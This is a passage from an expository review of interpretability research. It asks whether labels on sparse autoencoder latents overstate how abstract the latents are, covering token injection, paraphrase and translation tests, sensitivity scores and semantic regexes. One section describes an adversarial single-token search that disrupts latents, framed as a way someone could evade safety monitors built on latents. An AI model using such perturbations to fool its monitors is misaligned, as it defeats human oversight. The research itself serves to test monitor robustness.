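In their plain-language summary for the machine learning conference ICML, Ma and colleagues write that simple words and writing styles can explain most of the candidates. This conclusion applies to latents that researchers selected by comparing two kinds of text. An explainer given the "wait" latent's top excerpts might well have labelled it "the word 'wait'", which would be accurate. Finding out how many of these latents have overstated labels would require comparing their labels with the injection results.

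The candidates are also a highly selected sample. In the Gemma-3 models, they are 100 of 16,384 latents (0.6%), and the selection depends heavily on the dataset. For a given layer, the lists from mathematics and from general questions shared only 11 to 32 latents. A latent for reasoning in general should be on both lists, so the small overlap is further evidence that most candidates represent something narrower. However, some could represent a kind of reasoning that is mainly useful in mathematics.

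Taking the largest of eight effects should produce few false positives by chance. With 500 excerpts in each group, random variation in d has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so fewer than 1% of latents with no real response would reach 0.2 in any of the eight attempts. This estimate assumes that the group averages are roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for groups of 500 unless a few excerpts dominate.

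A bigger problem is that insertion might raise a latent's activation for reasons that have little to do with the particular tokens. Three stray words at the start of a news article make the text ungrammatical and shift every later word. A latent that responds to garbled text or to position could become more active whatever the words are. None of the eight methods inserts random tokens as a control. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, with candidates from mathematics, putting tokens at the start had the largest effect for 70% of latents. A latent that only detects a string should respond about equally wherever the string is, so position may matter for some of these latents. However, even a tiny advantage would make the start the best method. A control with random tokens would probably matter most for the weakly token-driven class.

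In the same configuration, Ma and colleagues compared the candidates' absolute activations. Inserting trigger tokens into ordinary text raised the mean from 417 to 550, closing 94% of the gap to the reasoning-text mean of 558. The median rose from 26 to 69, closing only 36% of the gap to the reasoning-text median of 144. Much of the rise in the mean apparently comes from some strongly active latents that aren't typical of the candidates.

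What a label claims determines how strongly a response to insertion counts against it. Suppose a latent for the string "watermelon" responds to insertion 99% of the time and a latent for the concept responds 90% of the time. A response is then only 1.1 times as likely from the string latent as from the concept latent. Now suppose a latent for the word "wait" also responds 99% of the time, but a latent for reasoning responds to "wait" inserted in a news article only 10% of the time. A response is then about ten times as likely from the word latent as from the reasoning latent.

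A feature's response to an inserted token counts against its label if the token doesn't make the label true of the text. Adding "lie" to a text doesn't make it deceptive, so a response to that word would count against the label "deception". Adding "perhaps" to a sentence does make it express uncertainty, so a response is compatible with the label "uncertainty expression". For labels that name a topic or an object, using the token in another sense is a better test.

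Even a latent labelled "reasoning" that responds to an inserted "wait" might detect more than the word. A language model predicts what comes next, so a "wait" in a news article might lead it to predict that the writer is about to correct something, and the latent could represent that prediction. The label "the word 'wait'" would then be too narrow, though "reasoning" would still be too broad.

A latent's failure to respond to inserted tokens isn't good evidence that it represents a concept. The inserted sequences are at most a few tokens long, so a latent that needs a longer phrase or a certain kind of sentence would probably count as context-dependent. Ma and colleagues tested such latents separately, with paraphrases and counterexamples written by another language model.

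They also edited the model's activations, amplifying each of three top candidates in Gemma-3-12B by adding twice its maximum activation while the model answered questions. Accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest was 26.7% without the edit and between 10% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The lowest GPQA score is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the edit interfered with the model's ability to give an answer at all. A score that low is therefore weak evidence about whether the latent represents reasoning.

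### Replacing a single token

Inserting trigger tokens tests whether they can activate a latent, while changing a different token and keeping the trigger tests whether the surrounding text can switch the latent off. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for single-token changes that disrupt latents as much as possible. They were concerned that someone could use such changes to evade a safety system that monitors latents.

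They studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. After each sentence, they added "The previous sentence is about" and recorded which latents were active at the end of that phrase. These latents should mostly reflect the model's representation of the sentence's topic, and need not depend on any one word. For each position in the sentence, a search algorithm used the model's gradients to shortlist 300 replacement tokens, tested samples of them, and repeated the process at least ten times. It also tried adding a token to the end of the sentence.

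One change usually replaced most of the strongest latents, typically leaving only 20% to 30% of them. For the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", changing "Depot" to "UITableView", a term from app programming, left 23.8%. The search could also make a sentence resemble an unrelated one. Changing "sales" to "defenses" in "Federated sales decline in August" raised its overlap with a headline about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj from 27.1% to 61.3%.

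Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual latents on or off, choosing five for each task. They report success for over 60% of the selected latents, and for about 90% when switching them off. These rates are averages over changes at every position in the sentence, so success didn't depend on replacing one crucial word. In "Colgate to cut workforce", for example, replacing "to" with "mycelium" moved one latent from 4th place to 1,247th. The attacks consistently failed only at switching on the latents that were least active for a sentence, probably because many of those never activate.

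The model itself seemed less affected. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect broad properties from the model's activations, such as whether a headline was about business. After the changes, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, so the broad topic was still in the activations even though the active latents were mostly different. But a probe for one broad property can't show whether finer details survived, and replacing "sales" with "defenses" changes what a headline means.

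Li and colleagues also attacked latents that people can easily interpret on Neuronpedia, this time recording activations at the words themselves. One latent in Gemma-2-9B is active on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". Its top excerpt describes a stabbing victim who "managed to grab a radio which he hurled against a post". Replacing the earlier word "several" with "Mesozoic" stopped the latent from activating on "hurled". The latent was also active on "radio" and "post", which a label about verbs would not predict.

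This example is evidence against a purely token-level account of the latent, because "hurled" didn't activate it in every context. It doesn't support a concept-level label either, since the victim still hurls the radio in the edited sentence. Most likely, either the latent activates only when certain words appear in a certain kind of context, or the strange word disturbed the model's activation enough to push the latent below its threshold.

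The success rates don't measure how often labels are wrong, because the search picks the most disruptive of many replacements, including ones that people would rarely write, such as "Mesozoic times" in a crime report. A latent could represent a concept reliably in ordinary text and still be vulnerable to such an attack. That vulnerability is still a problem for an auditor who relies on a "deception" latent, even if the label is accurate.

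### Synonym and deletion tests on labelled latents

Li and colleagues also ran a gentler test. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each sentence, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Although the meaning hardly changed, only 66% to 73% of the strongest latents stayed the same on average, depending on the model and SAE. However, none of the individual latents they had selected switched on or off.

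These two results are compatible because of how the individual latents were selected. The test for switching off used the most active latents, whose activation can drop the most. The test for switching on used the least active ones, some of which may never activate on any input. The latents that changed were presumably between these extremes.

The test also can't show whether a label is overstated. GPT-4.1-mini chose which word to replace, and the latent may not depend on that word. Li and colleagues also recorded the latents after "The previous sentence is about", so they didn't check whether a latent active on "doctor" would also be active on "physician".

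Systematic tests of that kind and deletion tests both seem to be rare for SAE latents with explainer-written labels. The closest evidence comes from individual examples of the same token used in two ways, such as the neuron for "most" that Huang and colleagues tested and the latent for "expected to" in the study by Boggust and colleagues.

A direct test would start with a random sample of latents whose labels name a concept. For each latent, researchers would replace the trigger word with a synonym in texts that activate it, and write new texts that use the trigger word in another sense. If the latent doesn't activate on the synonyms but does activate on the other sense, it responds to the token rather than the concept, and its label is overstated. If 30% of labels were overstated, a sample of 200 latents would be enough to estimate that share to within about six percentage points.

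## What happens when the wording changes and the meaning stays?

A paraphrase changes most of a text's wording at once, so it is a broader test than replacing one word with a synonym. The main results seem to conflict. Ma and colleagues tested supposed reasoning latents with paraphrases and counterexamples and rejected every one, but a study of translated sentences found that latents with topic labels usually stay active when a sentence is reworded, and often when it is translated.

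### A search for counterexamples

Token injection left Ma and colleagues with some candidate reasoning latents that barely responded to inserted tokens. These were the best remaining candidates for representing reasoning itself. The researchers took up to 20 from each of their 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, 248 in all. They then had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to show that each latent responds to something else:

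- Gemini reads the latent's top tokens and a few reasoning excerpts that strongly activate it, with the activation at each token. It proposes a hypothesis about the pattern the latent detects.
- It writes five texts that contain this pattern but no reasoning. It also writes five paraphrases of the reasoning excerpts, which should keep the content and the reasoning but change the vocabulary, grammar or style.
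- The researchers run these texts through the model and record the latent's highest activation in each.
- The cycle repeats until at least three texts of each kind have succeeded, or for ten rounds at most.
- Gemini reviews all the evidence and decides whether the latent represents reasoning.

The thresholds for a counterexample are strict. Suppose the latent's highest activation in the original reasoning excerpts is 1,000. A text without reasoning counts only if it activates the latent above 500. A paraphrase of a reasoning excerpt counts only if the activation stays below 50, so a drop from 1,000 to 100 isn't enough.

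None of the 248 latents passed, and Gemini was highly confident about 236 of them. The same procedure rejected all 117 latents that Ma and colleagues tested in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B.

One latent in Gemma-3-4B is active on a text in which someone works out how to share 17 pieces of candy between two children, beginning with "First, I should consider the division itself." Gemini hypothesized that the latent detects a writer announcing their next steps, with "I" followed by words like "need" and "should". Texts that Gemini wrote in this style about assembling a bookshelf and setting an alarm clock strongly activated the latent, but an impersonal version of the candy problem with the same division and remainder did not.

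"Reasoning" would clearly be too abstract a label for this latent. But "token-level" doesn't describe it well either, since inserting its top tokens had little effect. A label like "a writer announcing their next steps" is less abstract than "reasoning" but more abstract than a list of words. Many of the rejected latents have similar descriptions, such as formal academic framing or instructions that open with a purpose.

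### How common are the counterexamples?

A search like this can show that counterexamples exist, but it isn't designed to measure how common they are. Suppose a latent stays active on 90% of paraphrases. If Gemini writes 50 paraphrases over ten rounds, and each independently has a 10% chance of deactivating the latent, the probability that at least three deactivate it is 89%. So a latent that is quite robust to rewording would usually fail this half of the test.

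In practice, most searches ended much sooner. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 latents. About three quarters of the searches took one or two rounds, and three ran for all ten. Two rounds produce ten paraphrases, and if each had a 10% chance of succeeding, at least three would succeed only 7% of the time. Gemini's paraphrases must therefore have succeeded much more than 10% of the time. But Gemini wrote them after analysing what activates the latent, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary paraphrase would deactivate it.

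Ma and colleagues don't run this test on a latent that does follow a concept, which would be a useful comparison. If the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, also failed the test, then failing it would be weak evidence against the label "reasoning".

Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One text that supposedly contains no reasoning describes a prisoner who needs to hide from the guards, reach a ventilation shaft and open its grate with a small knife, which many people would call practical reasoning. Some of the paraphrases lose reasoning they are supposed to keep. In one original excerpt, the writer decides which ethical issues in AI development to consider first, but the paraphrase only asserts that the risks are greatest when developers collect data. It keeps the subject but drops the deliberation, so a latent for deliberation should be inactive on it.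 The procedure doesn't include a human check of the paraphrases, and Gemini both writes the counterexamples and gives the verdict.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents that supposedly represent reasoning and nothing else. Their results don't rule out latents that respond to both a verbal cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that a model represents across many latents.

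### The same sentence in four forms

Paraphrases written without looking at any latent give a better idea of how often latents stay active after rewording. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, created a set of such paraphrases from 300 sentences in FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. The sentences come from news, educational texts and travel guides, and each appears in English, Russian and Serbian.

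Serbian is useful because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A simple program can convert one script to the other without losing anything, so the language, wording and meaning stay the same while nearly every token changes. Karne cites earlier work by Verma and colleagues in which writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own script activated a largely different set of latents. But models rarely encounter most such languages in Latin letters, so unfamiliarity could explain part of the difference. That is less likely with Serbian, because both scripts are in regular use.

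Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases into Serbian and Russian. Two native speakers per language judged whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning and sounded natural, and they corrected those that didn't. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian. Most corrections changed one to three words. Each original sentence also has a partner, which is a sentence of similar length about something unrelated. The set contains 3,600 texts, counting four forms of each original, paraphrase and partner.

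Karne ran all of them through Gemma-3-27B and an SAE at each of its 62 layers, and compared which latents were active on different texts. The measure is the Jaccard index, the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a sentence activates latents 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its paraphrase activates 2, 3, 4 and 5. Three latents are active on both and five on at least one, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. It would be 1 if the two texts activated the same latents.

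The averages over all layers are easier to interpret as counts. If each text activates 20 latents, which is close to the real number at one of the middle layers, they correspond roughly to these:

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap | Shared latents out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters | Script | 0.73 | 17 |
| English sentence and its paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 | 15 |
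| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 | 13 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, wording and language | 0.39 | 11 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

Even when script, wording and language all change, a sentence and its translated paraphrase share about six more latents than two unrelated sentences do. English strings can't explain this, because the Russian text doesn't contain them. Some of the six may respond to things that accompany the meaning, like a number written in digits or the style of a news report, but shared meaning is the most natural explanation for most of them. The overlap is highest in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57, or about 15 latents out of 20.

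Paraphrasing an English sentence replaces about five of its 20 latents, even though the meaning stays the same. Switching a Serbian sentence between Latin and Cyrillic script replaces only three. The Cyrillic version usually has more tokens, but this difference in length explains only about 3% of the variation in overlap between sentences.

Karne found the same general pattern in the 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and in Llama-3.1-8B, though the overlap in Llama was lower (0.48 for a change of script). The pattern also held for SAEs with 16 times as many latents.

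### Latents at the end of a sentence

These overlaps don't show what share of all latents are concept-level, because Karne recorded activations only at the last token of each text, which in a written sentence is usually a period. A latent that is active only on the word "doctor" will normally be inactive by then, so it doesn't affect the overlap. The test mostly covers latents that carry information from earlier in the sentence to its end, and these are more likely than others to reflect its meaning.

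Latents for the period itself have the opposite effect. They can be active on almost every text in the set, whatever its language or subject, and probably account for some of the overlap between unrelated sentences, so 0.39 is only meaningful when compared with the 0.13 for unrelated text.

Karne also tried combining the tokens by averaging their activations over the whole sentence, which gave the same order of results but varied erratically between layers. Taking the highest activation gave overlaps close to 1 for almost every pair of sentences, including unrelated ones.

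### Do topic labels hold across languages?

Karne next asked whether individual latents behave as labelled. The labels came from Neuronpedia, which has them for layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the main set, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote another. A latent labelled "Olympic athletes" should be active on a sentence about a Polish Paralympic skier, whatever language the sentence is written in. A "miss" is a version of the sentence on which the latent is inactive.

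The choice of latents is crucial for interpreting the results. A latent entered the test for a given sentence only if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Another language model then read its label, and Karne kept those that describe a topic or meaning rather than spelling, formatting or a particular language. This left 6,843 pairs of a latent and a sentence. The miss rates were:

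| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian in Latin letters | Serbian in Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The average for the two Serbian scripts was 30.1% at layer 53, about four times the rate for English paraphrases and twice the rate for the Russian originals. The latents were still fairly specific to their sentences. At layer 53, they were inactive on about 95% of unrelated sentences. That figure was only about 78% at layer 16, so some early latents are active on a wide range of text.

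The miss rates for English would be higher without the selection. An overlap of 0.63 means that a paraphrase deactivates roughly 23% of the latents active on the original sentence, compared with 7% to 15% in this test. Latents that depend on the English wording are unlikely to be active on the Russian paraphrase, so the selection excluded most of them. The low miss rates therefore can't be used to estimate how robust topic labels are in general.

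The paraphrases also stay fairly close to the original wording. Claude was told to leave names, numbers and technical terms exactly as they were. If a latent depends on a skier's name or the word "diabetic", the English paraphrase still contains that string, although this can't explain why the latent is also active on the Russian one.

The selection also makes the gap between English and Serbian look larger. Each latent was already active on the English original, which shares many words with the English paraphrase, and on the Russian paraphrase, which shares many with the Russian original. Serbian had no such advantage, so Karne treats the gap as an upper limit.

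The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither was used in the selection. If anything, the Russian text should have favored Serbian Cyrillic, because the two share most of their letters and many similar words. Yet the latents missed Serbian Cyrillic more often than Serbian Latin, 1.35 times as often at layer 53. According to Karne, the most likely explanation is that the model was trained on less Serbian Cyrillic. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, while Russian accounts for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. An estimated 70% of Serbian text is in Latin letters. Miss rates were higher for the languages and scripts with less text, though three languages are too few to rule out other explanations.

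A model may still represent a concept when the latent misses a reworded sentence. Karne notes that a related, more general latent might be active instead. A more specific latent can also take over from a general one, which is called feature absorption. Or the latent might be active on the relevant word earlier in the sentence but not at the final token. A small drop in activation is sometimes enough to deactivate a latent, and at layer 31, about 12% of active latents were within 10% of their thresholds.

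These misses differ from the problem of a token-level latent with a topic label. One of the latents, labelled "Banking and financial institutions", activates on a sentence about the only bank in the Falkland Islands when the sentence is written in English, Russian or Serbian Cyrillic, but not in Serbian Latin. Since it activates on the Russian and Serbian Cyrillic versions, it can't be a latent for the English string "bank". Its label may be at the right level of abstraction and still lead an auditor to expect the latent to work equally well in every language.

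### Checking the misses by hand

To see whether the labels caused the Serbian misses, Karne read 60 of them. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the excerpts that most strongly activate the latent, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences.

In the other 42%, the latent was active on an English sentence and a Russian one, although neither contained the labelled concept. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" is active on a sentence about negotiators who are unsure what a group of prisoners is demanding. It presumably responds to something broader, such as crises in general, or to something else that the sentence shares with texts about emergencies. The label is inaccurate even in English, so a reader who relies on it would be surprised by the latent's activation rather than by its failure to activate in Serbian.

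So a miss in Karne's count often comes from a poor label rather than a latent that fails in Serbian. We can't correct the miss rates by multiplying them by 58%, because nobody checked how often the concept was present when the latent stayed active. The sample was also small, and Karne judged it alone, knowing which layer and script each case came from.

### Latents labelled by their surface form

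Karne's sorting of labels gives a rare count of how often explainers describe form instead of content. Of the 5,238 labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,413 (27%) describe a script, spelling, formatting or specific tokens, as do 968 of the 5,211 (19%) by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The labelled latents aren't a random sample, because Karne selected ones that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The percentages also cover a somewhat larger set than the 3,295 latents that the final test started from.

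Many latents active in two scripts have labels about form. Some of these labels could be too literal, but the choice of the final token is a simpler explanation. A latent for periods or sentence endings is active on both texts, and a label about punctuation is accurate for it. The counts at layer 16 fit this explanation. Latents with topic labels entered the test for about four sentences each and the others for about 25 each, as expected if many of the others respond to something present in most sentences.

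The difference between the two explainers matters more for the question of overstated labels. Claude and Gemini labelled nearly the same number of latents from the same layers, and one classifier sorted both sets of labels. Yet at layer 53, 45% of Claude's labels were about something other than content, compared with only 30% of Gemini's. If they labelled mostly the same latents, Gemini named a topic for many that Claude described by their form. Karne doesn't test which explainer was right, because the classifier was given only the labels, not the latents' activations.

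### New texts that resemble the old ones

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) wrote new texts that resemble a latent's activating excerpts, rather than paraphrasing individual excerpts. They define the latent's sensitivity as the share of these texts that activate it.

For each latent, GPT-4.1-mini received 15 short excerpts that activate the latent, ten with the highest activation and five drawn from the rest of the range with a preference for stronger activations. The model then wrote ten similar texts. If the latent is active on eight of them, its sensitivity is 0.8. The prompt doesn't include a label, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

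Tian and colleagues first tried adding labels to the prompt, which made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. After reading samples, they concluded that the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise. This is direct evidence of overly broad labels, since the prompt contained the same excerpts either way and the model did worse when the label was added. Tian and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and don't report the size of the effect.

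The main results are for an SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 tested latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, because each was tested on only ten texts. A latent that is active on 80% of similar texts has about a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less, but it would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the lowest scores must reflect a real lack of sensitivity.

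People also compared 62 of the new texts that failed to activate a latent with excerpts that did, without knowing which kind of text they were judging. They rated 79% of the 62 texts "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, close to the 83% for real activating text, and rated only one as unrelated. The latents therefore failed to activate on texts that seemed to people to fit the pattern.

Like high scores for labels, high sensitivity doesn't show that a latent is abstract. One example in the paper is a latent that is active on texts about watermelons, including a news item about an expensive variety and a record for eating the fruit. GPT-4.1-mini's new texts are about a sorbet, a craving during pregnancy and a birthday competition. The situations are all different, but each text repeats the word "watermelon". Three invented latents would do very differently on a test that avoids the word:

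| Latent active on | New texts that use the word | Texts about the fruit that avoid the word |
|---|---|---|
| The string "watermelon" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Watermelons, whatever the wording | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The string "watermelon" in recipes | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Sensitivity doesn't distinguish the token-level latent from the concept-level one, because a writer who imitates a set of excerpts repeats what they have in common. If the excerpts share a word, the new texts will contain it. Sensitivity does detect the latent with a hidden restriction on context, but that latent could fail in the same way if it responded to the concept only in recipes.

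Tian and colleagues checked whether GPT-4.1-mini was copying long passages. In the text leading up to the activating token, a new text and a real excerpt shared a sequence of at least five tokens in 3.1% of cases, compared with 3.7% for two real excerpts. Such copying is therefore unlikely to explain high sensitivity. But the check doesn't rule out repetition of a single trigger word, which is enough to activate a token-level latent.

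The sample probably favors simple latents too. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating excerpts in 2 million tokens, and those that often became inactive when the excerpts were shortened to about 20 tokens. These two rules removed 79% of the latents sampled from this SAE, including many that need a longer context. Among the remaining latents, average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. It was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

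### The same content in symbols and words

Some informal experiments compare larger changes of form. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 241 sets of short texts that mostly express the same thing in different ways, such as a sum written in symbols, in number words and as a phrase. For each topic and form, the post identifies the most specific latents.

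These latents mostly differed between forms of the same topic. Their average overlap was 0.15 in GPT-2 small and 0.18 in Gemma-2-9B, and in about a third of the comparisons there was no overlap. Yet in both models, the full pattern of activations, including the less specific latents, was more similar for texts on the same topic than for texts on different topics.

The low overlap is partly due to how the post selects latents. A latent for mathematical symbols distinguishes "8-3" from ordinary prose very sharply, so it will rank above a latent for subtraction that is moderately active on every version. The test texts are also short and few, and one of the seven categories compares phrases in French, Spanish and German that aren't exact translations. Still, the results suggest that the latents that most sharply distinguish a set of texts may be more closely tied to the texts' form than other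 latents are. These are often the latents that researchers are most tempted to label.

### Why the results for reasoning and for topics differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the results from Ma and colleagues and from Karne comes from how each study chose its latents. Ma and colleagues used a comparison that favors latents for phrases common in reasoning text, such as "I need to". Karne required every latent to be active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which excludes most latents that depend on an English phrase. If Ma and colleagues had required their candidates to be active on Russian translations of the same reasoning, many might not have reached the paraphrase stage.

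The studies also use paraphrases differently. Karne counts how many ordinary paraphrases deactivate a latent, while Ma and colleagues keep writing paraphrases until three deactivate it. Karne's topic latents failed to activate on between 7.3% and 14.8% of the English paraphrases. If each new paraphrase had the same chance of deactivating them, 50 attempts would produce at least three that did between 72% and 98% of the time. So most of Karne's latents might well fail the paraphrase half of Ma and colleagues' search too. The comparison is rough because Ma and colleagues use the latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Karne uses its activation on the last token.

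Finally, when a label names a process, it is harder to say what a paraphrase should preserve. A sentence about an Olympic skier is still about an Olympic skier after almost any accurate rewording, and native speakers can check this by reading it. But a text can contain reasoning as well as describe it. Turning "First, I should consider the division" into a statement of the answer keeps the facts but removes the reasoning. Rewriting each step in a formal, impersonal style keeps both. Only the second kind of paraphrase is a fair test of the label "reasoning", and Ma and colleagues' experiment includes both kinds. A person would have to sort them before we could tell how many of the 248 latents depend on the style in which the reasoning is written.

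## How can a label show how abstract its latent is?

An ordinary label often leaves the reader to guess how abstract the latent is. Boggust and colleagues designed a structured language for labels that requires the explainer to specify the level of abstraction. They call labels in this language semantic regexes, after regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text.

### The grammar of semantic regexes

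The language's three basic units are `[:symbol color:]` for the exact string, `[:lexeme color:]` for forms of the word, and `[:field color:]` for words related in meaning.

An explainer can combine these units. Two in a row mean that one directly follows the other, a vertical bar between them means "or", and a question mark makes a unit optional. A prefix restricts the whole pattern to a context. Here are two labels from the paper:

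`[:field political title:][:field last name:]`

`@{:context coding:}([:symbol for:])`

In words, the first means "a political title followed directly by a last name" and would match "Senator Smith". The second means "the exact string 'for', in computer code" and would match the start of a loop in a program but not "waiting for a bus".

The language also has a different expression for each of the three descriptions of the invented "bank" latent: `[:symbol bank:]`, `@{:context finance:}([:symbol bank:])` and `[:field financial institution:]`. An ordinary label like "banks and banking" could mean any of them.

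### Comparison with ordinary labels

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with labels from the two common prompts, one with five excerpts and the other with 20. They labelled 100 latents per layer from one set of SAEs on GPT-2 small and two sets on Gemma-2-2B, using GPT-4o-mini both to write the labels and to score them. Clarity is 1 if texts written to fit a label always activate the latent more than random texts do, and 0 if there is no difference. Detection used 50 activating and 50 random texts.

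| SAEs and measure | Five-excerpt prompt | 20-excerpt prompt | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 small, detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents, clarity | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents, detection | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents, clarity | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents, detection | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

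They conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural-language labels. That holds for clarity, but the 20-excerpt prompt scored higher on average on all five of their other measures, for all three sets of SAEs. Some of this gap could be because the explainer received only ten excerpts when it wrote a semantic regex. The scorer also sometimes misread the unfamiliar syntax.

The regexes did relatively better on clarity, which penalizes labels that are too broad, than on detection, which mainly penalizes labels that are too narrow. We would expect this if the regexes were narrower than the ordinary labels, though the scorer's mistakes could also explain it.

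Semantic regexes are shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for the ordinary labels. They are also more consistent. When given different samples of a latent's activating text, the explainer wrote the same regex 34% of the time, far more often than it repeated an ordinary label. Two latents in different layers of Gemma-2-2B both respond to the token "Advertisement". Their ordinary labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", which suggest different levels of abstraction, but both regexes were `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

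Boggust and colleagues counted these units in the labels of 1,000 latents per layer and found more abstract terms in later layers. Labels there had more units overall, with fewer lexemes and more fields. Ma and colleagues' direct measurements in Gemma-3-4B don't match this trend, since late latents depended more on particular tokens than middle ones did. The two studies used different models, so both results could be right, but the trend in the regexes also depends on how the explainer chose each level.

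In the study, 24 AI experts wrote three phrases to fit each label they saw. The label's score was the latent's highest activation on those phrases minus its activation on the near miss. Participants did as well or better with semantic regexes for nine of the 12 latents, but only about six people saw each label, so the result for any one latent is uncertain. The researchers chose latents for which both labels were accurate, so the study shows that people can understand a correct regex but doesn't test whether the format prevents overstated labels.

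### The explainer still chooses the level

A semantic regex can also overstate how abstract a latent is, because the explainer chooses the level of abstraction from the ten excerpts that activate the latent most strongly and is given no text on which it is inactive. In the paper's example, a latent for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift has the label `[:field musician:]`. A reader would expect the latent to respond strongly to "guitarist", but it doesn't.

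The prompt discourages some overstatements. The explainer must first look at the marked tokens and use a symbol if they are all the same, which should rule out `[:field financial institution:]` for the "bank" latent. But the next instruction is to add a context if all the excerpts share a topic. The ten strongest excerpts are all about finance, so an explainer that follows the instructions will write `@{:context finance:}([:symbol bank:])`, even though the latent is active on "bank" in any sense.

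The prompt also includes an instruction to use as few units as possible. For the GPT-2 latent that responds to "solved", "addressed" and "resolved", listing the strings takes three units, while a field for solving problems takes one. The instruction therefore favors the more abstract label, even if the latent responds only to those three words.

Fields are also no more precise than ordinary language. One worked example in the prompt is labelled `[:field human rights legislation:]`, and the label language has no rule for whether a sentence about asylum seekers belongs to that field. The format does provide a clear claim to test. A field should match members of the category that aren't in the excerpts, and a symbol with no context should match its string in text on any topic.

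### Temporal sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to train SAEs so that more latents follow meaning. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) observe that the subject of a passage usually stays the same from one token to the next, while grammar and word choice change quickly. They therefore designate 20% of the latents as high-level and train these to have similar activations on neighboring tokens, leaving the other 80% free to change.

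For each token, training reduces the sum of three terms:

$$\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_{\text{high}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_{\text{all}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha L_{\text{contrast}}$$

The first term is the error when only the high-level latents rebuild the activation $x_t$, and the second is the error when all the latents do. The third term compares neighboring tokens, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the list of high-level activations at token $t$ of text $i$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity between two such lists. For text $i$, half of the third term is

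$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}$$

where the sum covers every text in the batch. The other half swaps the roles of the two tokens.

In a batch of two texts, if a token's similarity is 0.8 with the previous token in its own text and 0.1 with the one in the other text, this half of the loss is 0.40. If both similarities are 0.8, it rises to 0.69. So a latent that is active on everything doesn't help lower the loss. The high-level latents have to stay the same within a text and differ between texts.

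Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, then tested them on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They trained probes on the latents to predict a token's part of speech (syntax), which question it came from (context), and the subject of that question, such as professional medicine (semantics). Temporal SAEs did significantly better than two other kinds of SAE on semantics and context, with little or no loss on syntax. The contrastive term seems to matter, because replacing it with a simple penalty on changes between neighboring tokens lowered accuracy in Pythia-160M by 7 percentage points on semantics and 10 on context.

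Staying active across tokens is not enough to show that a latent follows meaning across different wordings. A latent that activates at the word "patient" and stays active for the next 20 tokens depends on one word, but it would still help identify a medical question because the subject of an exam question is a coarse measure of meaning. A latent could also stay active because it tracks language, tone or formatting, which persist through a passage too.

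The losses elsewhere were small:

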